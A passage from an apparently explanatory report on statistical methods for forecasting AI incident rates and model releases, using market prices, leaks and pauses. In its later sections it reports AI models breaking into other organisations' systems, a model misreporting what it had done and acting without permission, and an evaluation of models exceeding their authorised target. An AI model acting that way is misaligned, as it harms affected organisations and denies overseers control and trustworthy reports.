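| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 3 | 67% | 42% |

In principle, the observation period should start when the event first became possible, because months in which no AI agent could have attacked a power grid are not evidence that agents are safe. But restarting it with each new model discards nearly all the evidence and produces alarmingly high estimates after every launch. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, and the last row comes close to that.

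All the figures in the table are probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that the original rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial, which usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events. Sevilla and Erdil concede that their version has the same weakness, because its imaginary event makes very low rates unlikely from the start.

Tom Davidson's generalised rule, which Open Philanthropy published for forecasts of human-level AI, lets the forecaster set the chance of success in the first trial. The other inputs are the number of imaginary successes, the start time and the definition of a trial. If the first-month chance of the power-grid event is 1% and there is one imaginary success, the three start dates give a 4%, 5% and 6% chance of the event in the next six months. The start date now hardly matters, because a few dozen months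 without an event are weak evidence about a risk that was small to begin with. The answer instead depends mainly on the 1%, which has to come from similar events or from judgement.

A different error can occur once the event has happened. Analysts often start a record at the first known case because nobody was looking before then. Such a record always contains at least one event, and counting that first event can inflate the estimated rate, so Sevilla and Erdil leave it out.

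Suppose the two incidents in the invented example happened nine and three months ago, and the record starts with the older one. The continuous-time formula then gives a 44% chance of another incident within three months. Counting the older incident as well would wrongly raise this to 58%.

### Giving old data less weight

The gamma-Poisson model treats the rate as unknown but constant. Developers keep releasing more capable models and people use them for more things, so an incident from last month is probably better evidence about next month than one from last year.

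Exponential forgetting reduces the weight of each incident as it ages. With a half-life of six months, an incident counts as half an incident after six months and a quarter after twelve. The months in the record must lose weight in the same way, or the estimated rate will be too low. The last 12 months then count as 6.5 months.

*Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data* (Chen, Irie and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to the number of visitors moving between sections of the Fox News website. Before adding the newest count, the method multiplies both parameters of the gamma distribution by a discount factor between 0 and 1. This leaves the mean rate unchanged but makes the estimate less certain. A six-month half-life corresponds to a monthly discount factor of 0.89.

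Rerunning the invented example shows how much the timing of the two incidents now matters. The rerun keeps the prior's half incident at full weight and assumes the rate stays constant for the next three months.

| Time since the two incidents | Half-life | Estimated rate per year | At least one in three months | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time in the last 12 months | None | 2.5 | 43% | 4.1% |
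| 3 and 9 months | 6 months | 2.9 | 45% | 6.4% |
| 1 and 2 months | 6 months | 4.0 | 56% | 11% |
| 10 and 11 months | 6 months | 2.0 | 34% | 3.6% |

The 56% forecast, which uses forgetting, is better than the 43% one if the danger has risen, but worse if the rate never changed and the two incidents came close together by chance.

A short half-life also makes the estimate noisier. One new incident adds 1.0 to the estimated yearly rate without forgetting and about 1.8 with a six-month half-life. If the true rate is a steady two a year, the estimate from a long record has a standard deviation of about 1.2 a year with a six-month half-life and 0.6 with a 24-month half-life. But after a sudden change in the true rate, the estimate takes one half-life, on average, to move halfway to the new rate. Halving the noise therefore makes the estimate take four times as long to adjust to a change.

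Chen and colleagues choose among discount factors by checking past forecasts. For each factor, they multiply the probabilities the model gave to the counts that followed. A higher product means a better fit. They had 110 half-minute counts in each series, but a developer with two incidents a year provides almost no data for this comparison, so the half-life has to be chosen largely by judgement. The same problem arises when forecasters' past scores are discounted by age.

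The right factor also depends on the data and the forecaster's goal. Chen and colleagues mostly used baseline factors between 0.9 and 0.99. *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) uses a factor of 0.5 for yearly immigration into the United States from 1820 to 1960, deliberately low so that the estimate follows the peaks.

A forecaster can also change the factor over time. When new counts were very improbable under the current model, Chen and colleagues temporarily lowered the baseline factor to 0.1, which discards most of the accumulated information and lets the estimate change quickly. They did this three times in one hour of data, during a surge of readers from the homepage to world news. A surprising month of AI incidents could be due to several old cases becoming public at once rather than a change in the underlying rate, so a forecaster who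 lowered the factor after every such month would overreact.

### Trends and sudden changes

Giving older events less weight does not account for a trend, so the estimate lags when the rate keeps rising. If the true rate doubles every year and an event's weight halves every six months, the estimate is on average a third below the current rate.

A trend model accounts for whether the rate is rising or falling. It usually assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line, log λ = α + βt, so the rate stays positive and grows or shrinks by a constant percentage per period. The slope, β, is hard to estimate from a few events. Suppose a developer had one incident in the first half of a year and three in the second. The best-fitting trend triples the rate every six months, which would mean nine incidents in the next half-year and 27 in the one after. But a rough 95% interval for the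 six-month growth factor runs from 0.3 to 29, so the data are compatible with both a decline and a rapid explosion of incidents.

Changepoint models assume instead that the rate stays constant for a while and then jumps. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the "run length", the time since the last jump. Whenever new data arrive, each possible run either continues or ends, with a probability the forecaster chooses in advance. Runs that predicted the new data well gain probability. The forecast is an average of the predictions from all possible runs, weighted by probability, and each prediction uses only the data since that run began.

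A version of the invented example with only two possibilities shows how this works. Both incidents happened in the last two months, after ten months with none. The forecaster gives a 20% chance that the rate changed two months ago and an 80% chance that it did not change. The prior for the rate is Gamma(1, 6), or one incident in six months, because the earlier Gamma(0.5, 0) gives no usable probability for the first count after a jump.

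If the rate changed, the chance of two incidents in the last two months was 4.7%. If it did not, the chance was 1.1%, because the ten quiet months before had lowered the estimated rate. The data therefore raise the probability of a change from 20% to 52%. The chance of at least one incident in the next three months is 62% with a change and 37% without one. Weighting these by the probability of a change gives a forecast of 50%. If the forecaster had started with a 5% chance of a change, the same data would have raised it only to 18%, and the forecast would be 42%.

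Statisticians have tested many changepoint methods on British coal-mining disasters that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962. They broadly agree that the rate fell in the late 1880s, around the time of the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887, but not on the rest of the history:

- *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) describes a fall from about three disasters a year to about one.
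- *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) fits three periods, with rates of 3.25, 1.15 and 0.27 a year and changes in 1886 and 1947.
- In *Approximate simulation-free Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint models with dependence within segments* (2010), a model with two changes is again the most likely, but gradual drift also remains plausible.

If 112 years of data can't settle how many times the rate changed, a few years of AI incidents probably can't either.

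The coal data also show how long it can take to recognise a change in the rate. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* compares immediate estimates of a year's rate with estimates made after more data had arrived. The immediate estimates were very unstable, and the date of the change settled only after about 25 further years. A forecaster needs the current rate and can't wait that long, so has to use the unstable immediate estimates.

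### Borrowing evidence from other developers

When one developer has too few incidents to estimate its rate, a forecaster can use the records of similar developers or similar types of incident. Partial pooling is a compromise between treating them all as identical, which would ignore real differences, and treating each one separately, which would give a rate of zero to any developer that had a year without incidents.

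Suppose five developers, in another invented example, had 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5 serious incidents last year. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4. If all five had the same rate, the variance would be about 2, equal to the mean. The forecaster attributes the remaining 2 to real differences between developers and uses a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 as the prior for each developer. With time measured in years, this is Gamma(2, 1).

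After one year of data, a developer with n incidents has an estimated rate of (2 + n)/2 a year. That is halfway between its own record and the group average. The table shows the chance of at least one incident in the next three months:

| Incidents last year | Partly pooled rate per year | Developer's own record only | All developers identical | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 39% | 21% |
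| 1 | 1.5 | 22% | 39% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 53% | 39% | 45% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 71% | 39% | 56% |

Each developer's own record would count for more with more years of data. After four years, it would make up 80% of the estimate, and the group average would make up the other 20%.

Partial pooling misleads when the groups differ for a reason the forecaster already knows. Suppose the developer with five incidents is the only one whose agents can act freely on the internet, and its true rate is five a year. Its chance of three or more incidents in a quarter is then 13%, but partial pooling gives 7%. The estimate is too low because it draws on the other four developers, whose records are mostly evidence about a different product. This is also the case where a safety office would most need a warning.

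The developer might instead have five times as many users as the others. Then incidents per user could be the same everywhere, and the forecaster should pool rates per user instead of raw counts. Or the developer might report a larger share of its incidents.

Separating the developers of internet agents from the developers of chatbots would help with the first problem, but each division makes the groups smaller. The size of the differences between developers is also hard to estimate from five counts. If the developer with five incidents had reported only three, the variance would have been 1.8 and the mean 1.6, which would have implied almost no real differences between the five.

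### Which events belong in the record?

All of these methods start from a reference class, the list of past events that the forecaster considers relevant. No formula can correct a badly chosen reference class. The release forecasts for OpenAI, for example, depended heavily on which models counted as flagships.

The same problem arises with the invented developers. Consider one of the two developers with a single incident last year, and suppose that six of the group's ten incidents happened in the last four months. With the Gamma(0.5, 0) prior throughout, three classes give these chances of at least one incident at that developer in the next three months:

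| Reference class | Incidents | Months of experience | Chance in the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| This developer, last 12 months | 1 | 12 | 28% |
| All five developers, last 12 months | 10 | 60 | 40% |
| All five developers, last 4 months | 6 | 20 | 60% |

The developer's own history is the most specific, but it contains only one event. The group's history has more events, but the companies may be less alike. The last four months provide the most recent data, but someone may have picked that period because it looked alarming.

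Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that the reference class problem is easier when a forecaster makes predictions about many cases at once, but that statistics alone can't solve it when estimating the probability for a single case. With thousands of cases, a forecaster can check whether predictions hold up within each class, but a forecaster asking whether one developer will have a serious incident this winter will see only one outcome.

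Forecasters can partly address this by publishing the forecast under several classes, chosen before they look at the results, and explaining why each one might apply. Readers can then see how much the forecast depends on the choice of class and whether that choice affects their own decision. An office that would put an extra investigator on call at any probability above 25% would do so under all three classes in the table, while one with a threshold of 50% would first have to decide whether the last four months are a better guide than the whole year. This method doesn't show which class is right, and a forecaster could still leave out an inconvenient one.

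## What signs show that a release is near, delayed or cancelled?

A forecast based on past release dates leaves out everything a developer has done since its last launch. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI promised GPT-6 Astra "soon". A forecast from the gamma model the next day would have put the chance of a launch on 3 September at only about 3.6%. Forecasters can do better by watching for signs such as developers' stated dates, outside testers' access, model names in code or cloud listings, appearances on public leaderboards, and press reports. In 2026 some of these signs preceded a release by days or weeks, and others were false alarms.

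### How far a sign should move a forecast

A sign is useful if it appears more often before a release than at other times. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × P(sign | release) / P(sign | no release)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is the chance of seeing the sign if a release is coming within the forecast period, divided by the chance of seeing it if none is coming.

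Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 20% chance of release in the next two weeks, or odds of 0.25, and the model's name then appears in the code of the developer's own software. Suppose also that such names appear before 60% of releases and in 10% of the two-week periods that don't lead to one. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the odds to 1.5 and the probability to 60%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 10% figure, the share of periods without a release in which the name still appears. If the developer often leaves unreleased names in its code and the share is really 30%, the likelihood ratio is only 2 and the probability of a release rises from 20% to just 33%. The absence of a sign is also evidence. With the original figures, two weeks of searching without finding the name would lower the forecast from 20% to 10%.

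A leak preceded the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. That day, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 93% chance that OpenAI would announce the model by the end of the day, up from 64% a week earlier. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) links the rise to the leak, which came from OpenAI's Codex tool.

If the leak had been the only news that week, the change in price would imply a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. The price for a release by 30 April rose from 89% to 98.9%, which implies a ratio of about 11. Both ratios are rough, because traders may have had other news and a week without a release should by itself have lowered both prices. The leak also gave little warning, since traders already thought a release within days was likely.

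Under Polymarket's rules for Gemini 3.5, which Accrue reproduces, placeholder text or a version name on Google's website does not count as a release unless the public can use the model. A trader who bets because a name has leaked still needs the model to launch before the market's deadline.

### Two reports of the same leak

Forecasters can multiply the likelihood ratios for several signs only if the signs are independent given the outcome. In the invented example, suppose a second website also reports the name in the code. Multiplying by 6 again would raise the probability from 60% to 90%. But if the second website copied the first, its report would have appeared whether or not a release was coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 60%.

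A second report sometimes adds a little evidence. If the second website checked with its own source, that source might confirm the story twice as often when a release is coming as when it isn't. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and the probability would rise from 60% to 75%. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the second report was, given that the first had already appeared.

A stock-market prospectus can reveal a delay before it makes headlines. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October 2026 that its next model would be delayed by "more than a month" to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) against theft. On 30 November, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He added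 a second aim, making the model's behaviour match human intentions more closely. A forecaster who had read the prospectus when it came out had known of the delay for 35 days and should have changed their forecast little after the announcement.

Company filings may deserve more attention from forecasters. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which a rumour or a chief executive's remark usually doesn't.

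### Developers' own dates

A developer's release dates can be wrong, even though it knows more than anyone else about its plans. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai said at the company's I/O conference in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would launch in June, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), but Google never released the model.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra were much more reliable. The model launched two days after OpenAI said "soon". At launch, OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users would get access "over the coming days", and the first of them had it a day later.

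The difference is probably due to how much work was left. OpenAI had a finished model and was deciding who would get it first. Google was still trying to improve its model after the promised release month had begun. Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026) reports that Google added more programming examples to the training data in late June, with disappointing results. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but a release date a month or more away for an unfinished model deserves a much lower likelihood ratio than a promise of access within days.

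A missed stated release date is evidence that something went wrong, and the problem may take months to fix, so forecasters should not simply move the expected release to the following week. For Gemini 3.5 Pro, they should also have raised the probability of cancellation.

### Access for outside testers

Developers usually let outsiders test a leading model before its general release. OpenAI announced outside testing of Astra 27 days before its launch. According to El Balad's *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا*, Google first presented Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and limited access to trusted cyber-defence organisations in a programme called Fairwind. It opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

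Testing can also end without a release, so forecasters learn less from the fact that testing has started than from when it started and which problems the testers found. In July 2026, for example, Google said it was "currently testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model, and other models with partners", according to Business Today. That alone was not strong evidence that the Pro model was a few weeks away, though readers could have taken it as such.

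Much of this testing is private, so Reworr, a researcher at Palisade Research, looked for an indirect sign of it. OpenAI's red-team members, who search new models for safety problems and other weaknesses, get access a few weeks before launch. Reworr suspected that intensive testing would leave them less time for social media. The idea comes from side-channel analysis, which means using indirect evidence to infer what a system is doing, such as estimating a factory's production from its electricity use.

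Reworr took the names of about 30 red-team members from OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models), collected their Twitter posts and compared their activity with release dates. Activity dipped slightly before launches, but Reworr judged the signal too weak to rely on. The sample was small, and Twitter's limits on data collection made it hard to gather more data.

A larger sample might show whether the dip is real, but even a real dip could be a weak sign. For example, if activity fell before 60% of launches and in 50% of other periods, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and a dip would raise a 20% forecast only to 23%. The method also relies on system cards to identify testers, but these list people who tested earlier models, and different people may test the next one.

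Reworr suggests combining several weak signs, such as social media activity, code changes and hiring. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 2.5 and raise a 20% forecast to 38%. But these signs may not be independent, because several could easily have the same cause. A holiday, for example, would reduce both Twitter posts and code changes.

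### Leaderboards, rumours and press reports

Arena is a website where people compare the answers of AI models and vote for the better one. Developers sometimes test unreleased models there under invented names. IT之家 reported that in July 2026, a user found Gemini 3.5 Pro on Arena under its own name and ran one test before the model disappeared, about 30 minutes after going online. No launch followed, although the appearance of an unreleased model on a public site seems like strong evidence that one is near.

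In the middle of the same month, social media posts said the model was code-named "Cappuccino", listed its features and gave a release date of 17 July. 新智元's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱* describes people counting down the 48 hours to the launch. Bloomberg then reported that the model was months behind schedule. If the many accounts behind the posts all relied on one source, a forecaster should have counted their posts as a single piece of evidence.

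Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, covered the same story on 16 July. About a week later, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and a restricted cybersecurity model, but no Pro model, according to InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026). On 11 August, IT之家 reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had suggested Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. Rumours of a launch continued in late August, when a user mentioned talk of an announcement "today or sometime next week" in the Google developer forum thread *Will the Gemini 3.5 Pro API be available on the AI Studio*.

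The reports of delay were correct, unlike the rumours of a launch. This doesn't prove that Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis have better sources, because it is much easier to predict that a model won't appear in the next few weeks than that it will. If a developer launches a flagship every 56 days on average, a forecast of no launch in the next 48 hours will be right about 96% of the time, even without inside information. Bloomberg's report was more impressive because it predicted a delay of months and gave a specific reason, weak coding performance.

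The table collects the signs whose outcome is known. Lead time means the time from the sign to the release.

| Sign | Model | Lead time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer wrote "soon" | GPT-6 Astra | 2 days | Release |
| Developer gave a month | Gemini 3.5 Pro | – | No release |
| Announcement of outside testing | GPT-6 Astra | 27 days | Release |
| Access for selected organisations | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 days | Release |
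| Testing with partners | Gemini 3.5 Pro | – | No release |
| Leak from the developer's software | GPT-5.5 | Up to about a week | Release |
| Appearance on Arena | Gemini 3.5 Pro | – | No release |
| Rumours of an exact date | Gemini 3.5 Pro | – | No release |

Four of the eight signs were false alarms, but all four were about one model. If Google had solved the coding problem in June, all four might have counted as successes. These are also only the cases that attracted attention, and nobody seems to have counted how many names in code or appearances on leaderboards are not followed by a release. Without that count, P(sign | no release) and the likelihood ratio are both guesses.

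### When a model may never come out

The formulas for waiting times assume that the event will happen eventually, so the cumulative probability approaches 100%. But a developer can cancel a model, rename it or restrict it to selected users. Statisticians call these competing outcomes, because once one has happened the others can't, or at least not in the way the question describes.

Suppose a model faces two hazards. Each week in which it is still waiting, there is a 17% chance of release and a 3% chance of cancellation. The probability of release by the end of week t is the cumulative incidence:

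F_release(t) = S(0) × h_release(1) + S(1) × h_release(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h_release(t)

Here h_release(s) is the hazard of release in week s, and S(s) is the chance that the model is still waiting at the end of that week. S(0) is 1, and S falls each week by both hazards:

S(s) = S(s − 1) × (1 − h_release(s) − h_cancel(s))

The chance of release in week 1 is 17%. There is an 80% chance that the model is neither released nor cancelled that week, so week 2 adds 0.80 × 17%, or 13.6 percentage points, bringing the chance of release by the end of week 2 to 30.6%. The chance of cancellation is calculated the same way, with the cancellation hazard in place of the 17%.

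| End of week | Released | Cancelled | Still waiting | Release forecast that ignores cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 41% | 53% |
| 8 | 71% | 12% | 17% | 77% |
| 12 | 79% | 14% | 7% | 89% |
| No deadline | 85% | 15% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows the result of a common mistake, which is to use the 17% hazard alone, as if a cancelled model could still be released. The error is small over a month, but it grows to ten percentage points by week 12 and eventually equals the 15% chance of cancellation.

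In the example, the odds of release versus cancellation stay the same however long the wait. For real models, a long delay probably makes cancellation more likely, because rivals move ahead and the developer's next generation gets closer. By August, Google had to decide whether Gemini 3.5 Pro was still worth releasing shortly before Gemini 4.

A chance of cancellation around 15% is at least plausible for OpenAI. It released six flagships between January and November 2026 and publicly cancelled one, a cancellation rate of 14%. But with only seven models, the 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 58%. The count also leaves out any models that OpenAI dropped without announcing it.

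### What the market price for Gemini 3.5 Pro included

Traders could bet on Gemini 3.5 Pro at Kalshi, a prediction market in the United States. SailGP's *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026* (2026), a guide with links to such exchanges, quotes 50 cents for "yes" and 56 cents for "no". It gives the deadline as 1 August in one place and 16 August in another, so it isn't clear which contract the prices are for.

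A winning contract pays $1. Buying both sides would have cost $1.06, so the prices imply a probability of release between 44% and 50%. Google met neither deadline, so a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 for either date.

The price combined all the ways the contract could fail. A trader who was certain the model would come out eventually, but saw a 50% chance of a delay past the deadline, would have paid the same as one who saw equal chances of a prompt release and a cancellation. But for a later deadline, such as December, the first trader should have given a release a high probability, while the second should have stayed near 50%.

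Polymarket's rules for Gemini 3.5, as Accrue reproduces them, exclude products labelled Gemini 4. If Google had finished its delayed Pro model and sold it as Gemini 4, users might have seen a late release, but under the contract it would have counted as no release. It is not publicly known whether Gemini 4 Argon used any of the work on 3.5 Pro.

Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by asking about a model's role instead of its name. The question "Will Google release Gemini 3.5 Pro by 31 October?" resolved as no, but "Will Google release a new top Pro model by 31 October?" would have resolved as yes if its rules accepted Argon, which The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026) describes as the replacement for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

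### Restriction and withdrawal

A restricted launch is sometimes a stage on the way to a general release, but forecasters can't assume that one will follow. Argon had a restricted launch on 30 September and reached ordinary subscribers on 13 October. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the first date as a "teasing" of the model and the second as its arrival for everyday users. By contrast, InternetUA reports that Google intended Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, its cybersecurity model from July, only for a limited group of partners and government bodies.

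Access to a model can also be interrupted after its release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* dates the restoration of access to 1 July. In mid-July, Business Today described Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 as released "after government checks". A forecasting question about whether Anthropic would release Fable 5 in June could resolve as yes on launch day, even though a company that planned to use the model on 30 June would not have had access.

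Such a company needs the probability that the model is available on a given day, which is the chance of a release by that day multiplied by the chance that the developer hasn't withdrawn the model since. If these are 80% and 90%, the model has a 72% chance of being available. Developers can also withdraw models for commercial reasons. According to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026), Google removed Argon from the Gemini app when it launched Neon on 18 November, 36 days after Argon's general release.

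### A failed safety test: GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model that a developer dropped for safety reasons. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 September, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. In internal tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it was worse at asking for permission before going ahead with tasks, sometimes with outside tools.

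OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont calls the decision a delay and Zeff calls it a cancellation. The difference mattered to anyone forecasting whether GPT-6.1 Astra would be released by the end of the year. Zeff's account was the better guide, because OpenAI planned to focus on the safety of future models and its next flagship release was GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

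The public had little warning before 28 September. Forecasters could know that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, but the pause didn't rule out the launch of a model it had already trained. The cancellation of one model didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation, on 29 September.

Incidents can affect releases by prompting new tests. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI hasn't said that GPT-6.1 Astra failed this test, but that model's tendency to act without permission is the same kind of problem. The July incident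 probably made it harder for a model to pass testing in September.

### How much to lower the hazard

A simple way to include such news is to multiply the release hazard by a factor r at every point in time. This raises the survival function to the power r. For example, halving the hazard turns a 49% chance of no release into a 70% chance, because 0.70 is the square root of 0.49.

On 28 September, 25 days had passed since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Without the news, the gamma model gave a 56% chance of another flagship by 31 October. The table compares this with two lower hazards, using the rule that excludes cheaper models such as GPT-6.1 Sol:

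| Hazard after 28 September | New flagship by 31 October | New flagship by 31 December | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 98% | 0.16 |
| Halved | 33% | 86% | 0.07 |
| Reduced to a quarter | 18% | 62% | 0.09 |

No flagship appeared by the end of October, but GPT-6.2 Astra did in November. The largest reduction therefore gave the best forecast for the first deadline and the worst for the second. In September there was no record of similar cancellations from which to estimate the reduction, so the table only shows how sensitive the forecast is to it. The outcomes also suggest that the effect of a failed test fades after some weeks, which a permanent reduction doesn't allow for.

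The 75-day gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is weak evidence of a delay by itself, because under the gamma model about 20% of gaps would last at least that long. OpenAI's plan to launch in October is better evidence. That launch would have come 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra, so the cancellation delayed the next flagship by 17 to 47 days.

High risk ratings don't necessarily prevent a launch. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, and it was also rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded by adding monitoring and tightening its filters, and released the model to paying users. GPT-6 Astra was also released despite a "Critical" rating, so the rating has not been a reliable sign of cancellation.

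### Pauses in training and pauses in release

In 2026, several developers announced pauses after disclosing incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' systems. The effect of a pause on the next release date depends heavily on what the developer stops.

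If a pause stops all releases for d days, the chance of a release within t days falls to what the chance within t − d days would normally be. If the daily chance of a release is otherwise constant and the mean wait is 56 days, a six-week pause lowers the chance of a release within 60 days from 66% to 27%.

A pause in training needn't delay a model that is already finished. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as *Path to Astra* describes. GPT-6 Astra still launched on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, exactly the average gap. The pause may have delayed a later model instead, perhaps one whose planned date was never public.

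In the second pause, in late September, OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont. A pause with a condition instead of an end date is harder to include in a forecast because the forecaster needs a second distribution, for when the developer will consider the condition met, and has almost no data for it.

According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta, too, had held back a model, one of its Muse models, because of safety and security concerns. To estimate how much this lowered the hazard of release, a forecaster would need Meta's original planned launch date.

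Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed pre-training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company would then wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones. The release pause matters for forecasts about the next few months, while the pre-training delay mostly affects a later model.

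Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The case therefore shows that stricter safety standards can slow development, but it is weaker evidence that incidents do. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could delay the model further if he was not satisfied by January. January is therefore the earliest likely start for training, and a release forecast should allow for a later one.

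*Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the whole announcement because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. That is a good reason not to treat the announced six weeks as a measured delay. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, but these releases are less persuasive as evidence that nothing changed, since they came from training that Anthropic had finished earlier.

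Anthropic also delayed releases over safety before the incidents of 2026. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure of its safety. *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which he said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Past release gaps therefore already include some safety delays, and lowering the release hazard for every new statement about caution would partly double-count them. A specific cancellation or a halt in general release justifies a larger change to the forecast, especially for deadlines within the next few weeks.

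## How well have markets, platforms and AI systems forecast releases?

Traders on prediction markets follow the same leaks, statements and delays as other forecasters, and their bets set a price that reflects this evidence. The forecasting website Metaculus collects predictions without betting, and AI systems now forecast on both kinds of site. The record of release-date forecasts is short, but forecasts made before release are still available for several models that had come out by late 2026.

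### From contracts to a distribution over dates

A dated contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. At 40 cents, traders should be willing to buy if they think the chance is above 40% and sell if they think it is lower, so the price serves as a rough probability, although buyers and sellers quote different prices and some exchanges charge fees. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee as 7 cents × price × (1 − price) per contract, or about 1.8 cents at a price of 50 cents.

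Exchanges often list the same event with several deadlines. These contracts form a ladder, in which each price is a cumulative probability. The difference between two neighbouring prices is the chance of a release between the two deadlines. In mid-August 2026, Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) had the following prices:

| Deadline | Price | Period | Chance of release in that period |
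|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | Up to 15 August | 1% |
| 31 August | 13% | 16–31 August | 12% |
| 15 September | 40% | 1–15 September | 27% |
| 30 September | 78% | 16–30 September | 38% |
| 31 October | 89% | October | 11% |
| – | – | Later or never | 11% |

Spreading the probability evenly within each period puts the median at about 19 September. The first paying ChatGPT users got the model on 4 September, 15 days earlier.

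A ladder doesn't show when a release is most likely between two deadlines, and its last row combines a late release with a cancellation. Its prices can also be inconsistent. On 2 September, sellers on Kalshi asked 94 cents for a contract on GPT-6 being released before November and 93 cents for one on its release before 2027. The later contract should cost at least as much, because it also covers any release before November. Hari blames thin trading in the later contract.

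On Metaculus, each forecaster submits a probability distribution over dates, and the site combines these into one (a later section covers the rules). Readers can see the combined distribution's median, an interval, and the probability for any date. Forecasters don't have to lock up money until the answer is known, so the site suits questions that may stay open for years. But a forecaster who has stopped paying attention loses no money by leaving an outdated prediction in place.

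### Long-range forecasts of GPT-5 and GPT-6

About 1,200 people forecast the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?*, which opened in 2023. Their final combined forecast was 14 August 2025, one week after OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. The question had been open for more than two years, but forecasters could update until the launch, so the final date mostly reflects what they knew in the last few weeks.

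GPT-6 is a harder test because an early forecast of its release is available. In autumn 2025, 15 Metaculus forecasters had a combined median release date of 6 May 2027, with an interval from 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028. GPT-6 Astra came out eight months before the median and about ten weeks before the interval began.

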